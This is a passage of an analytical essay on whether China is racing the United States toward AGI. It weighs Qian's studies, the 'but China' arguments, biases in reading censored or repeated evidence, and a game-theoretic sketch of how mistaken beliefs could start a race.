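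He also warns against mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people will act as we would in their place. In 1977 American intelligence found what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy it could usefully drop a bomb on.

Many Americans in the AI debate reason that whoever first gets AI to improve itself will win. If they assume Chinese leaders agree, they will expect those leaders to race. Qian argues that even if Beijing did decide to race, it would not rush to build the software superintelligence that American laboratories have in mind. An analyst who watched only for very large training runs might then miss a programme built around robots. Qian thinks each side imagines the kind of AGI that suits its own resources, so neither is well placed to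 recognise what the other is building.

Chinese researchers do not necessarily think differently from American ones. Zhipu and Moonshot are putting more effort into coding agents, much as American companies are.

### Censorship, copies and old news

Officials, academics and commentators often tell critics "You don't understand China!" Sinocities' *You Don't Understand China!* notes that some people say this only to shut down an opinion they dislike, and that China makes itself hard to study, partly through censorship.

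The Chinese news article about *AI 2027* left out the scenario's espionage and its plot against the party. A cautious editor would have cut these whether or not China was racing toward AGI, so the omission is no more informative than the popular forum. A reader who thought the article was complete might still have concluded that Chinese editors saw AGI as a purely American affair, while a more suspicious reader might have concluded that Beijing was hiding a race. To treat the cut as evidence of a race, an analyst would need some reason to think editors were more likely to make it if China was racing.

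Repetition can be just as misleading. Suppose a party newspaper prints a slogan that is twice as likely to appear if the leadership is racing toward AGI than if it isn't. An analyst who had put the chance of a race at 20% should now put it at 33%. If she finds the slogan in four more newspapers and counts each as independent evidence, she reaches 89%. But if those editors were under orders to copy the first newspaper, the copies add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 33%.

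Americans have done something similar with the State Council's 2017 plan to make China the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is only one piece of evidence however many people cite it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Within a few years, the plan had helped inspire a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by a defence contractor and a think tank, and Mark Zuckerberg was warning the Senate about Chinese competition when asked about regulation.

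People who doubt that there is a race can also count the same evidence twice. The Transformer article draws largely on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the Wire China essay that makes the case against a race. Qian published her studies in ChinaTalk, which had sided with the Skeptic in its own debate. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately.

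Evidence also goes out of date. In 2025 Qian wrote that Zhipu was the only Chinese AI start-up, apart from DeepSeek, that openly claimed to be interested in AGI. By 2026 she was criticising Western observers for overlooking a growing number of others. Her 2025 claim was doubtful even then, because Moonshot's founder had already called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next decade. The Believer and the Skeptic were also arguing about chip clusters as they stood in early 2025, before Chinese companies greatly increased their spending.

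### The "but China" arguments

Qian criticises six claims that she calls the "but China" bundle, which people in Washington use to argue that it would be too risky for the United States to regulate AI or slow it down. Three are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about results (sales, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She thinks people who make these claims mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole.

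People often cite Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who both returned from the United States, as examples of China's growing pool of talent. But most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. In 2025, researchers of Chinese origin reportedly made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory they lack, so people are mistaken when they treat electricity as a capability rather than a resource.

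Government documents that treat data as a strategic asset have contributed to the belief that China has a data advantage. But Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, material, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and outside crawlers cannot access apps such as WeChat. More of the progress now comes from post-training, and China's specialised data industry for this is still young.

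She thinks none of these three advantages would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. She presents the "but China" arguments as a symptom of anxiety, which makes people overreact to evidence that confirms it.

Her case on electricity is strongest over a short period. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and is building 39 nuclear power plants while the United States is building none. He agrees that chips are the constraint but thinks China would have almost every other advantage if it overcame that. She is discussing a slowdown lasting months, while he is considering a much longer contest. Her other point, that China trails the United States in electricity per person, is weaker because a data centre needs spare power near its site, and population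 size is a poor guide to that.

Some of her own inferences are open to the objections she raises. She bases her picture of opinion in Washington partly on conversations during a single trip, and the people she met may not be typical. Commercial interest is also a simpler possible explanation than the anxiety she cites, since Transformer describes companies that use the race story to win contracts and avoid regulation.

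Her main figure on talent follows researchers who were working in the United States in 2019, so it leaves out those who never went there. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work.

She relies heavily on the Epoch Capabilities Index to show that China is behind. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford argues that a lead depends on who is using a model and for what. A company that wants to run a strong model on its own servers, without the developer's permission, may be able to do things with a Chinese model that it can't do with an American one. This makes "behind" too simple a description of Chinese AI, but it doesn't undermine her conclusion about slowing down, which is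 mainly about the most capable models.

Qian's earlier study of Chinese routes to AGI has bigger problems. She wrote that the Shanghai institute and MiniMax were trying to do recursive self-improvement based largely on their own claims, which may reflect their ambitions more than their achievements. She also inferred from similar wording that scientists had influenced the Five-Year Plan. One of her examples is 群体智能 ("swarm" or "collective" intelligence), which Ya-Qin Zhang used in a 2025 speech. The State Council's 2017 plan already contained the term, so he may have borrowed it from the government.

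### Could a mistaken belief start a race?

In December 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said on a podcast quoted by Qian that he was thankful China did not seem very "AGI-pilled". He worried that if this changed, China would have to pay more to catch up because it had started late, and that the results could be dangerous.

American policy might cause that change. If Washington wrongly believed that China was racing, it might restrict chips further and fund a crash programme. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage and start their own programme. Americans would take the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right. Transformer reports that the race story already appears to be distorting AI governance debates in both countries and undermining cooperation.

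Whether a spiral like this could begin depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that each government values the outcomes at 10 if both hold back, 7 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if only the other side races. If Beijing thinks the probability that Washington will hold back is *q*, then holding back is worth 10*q* to Beijing and racing is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Beijing does better to hold back if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%, and to race if it is below. An American crash programme could push Beijing's estimate below 57% and start a race that neither government wanted.

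If racing alone were worth 12 to Beijing, however, it would do better to race whatever Washington did, and American restraint would only give it the lead. People who want the United States to press ahead fear that this is the case. 80,000 Hours summarises their argument that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

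Under this argument, even a 20% chance that China is racing could justify precautions. Preparing for a race that isn't happening would waste money and damage relations, but a government that ignored a real one might never recover.

The best response is that some precautions are less provocative than others, and that slowing down may do less harm than Sacks suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely behind the United States. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models through distillation, reuse methods that American laboratories have already proved, and sometimes train on the same specialised data for less money.

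If American laboratories held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American laboratories' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, well above other estimates of seven and nine times. These estimates are uncertain, and a Chinese leadership determined to reach AGI first might respond to an American slowdown by spending much more.

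So far, American pressure seems to have encouraged a race in chips more than a race to AGI. Beijing turned away most of the H200s, which benefited Chinese chipmakers, and it has not publicly announced a counterpart to the AGI Manhattan Project that the USCC proposed. But better Chinese chips would make it easier for a later leadership to race toward AGI if it wanted to.
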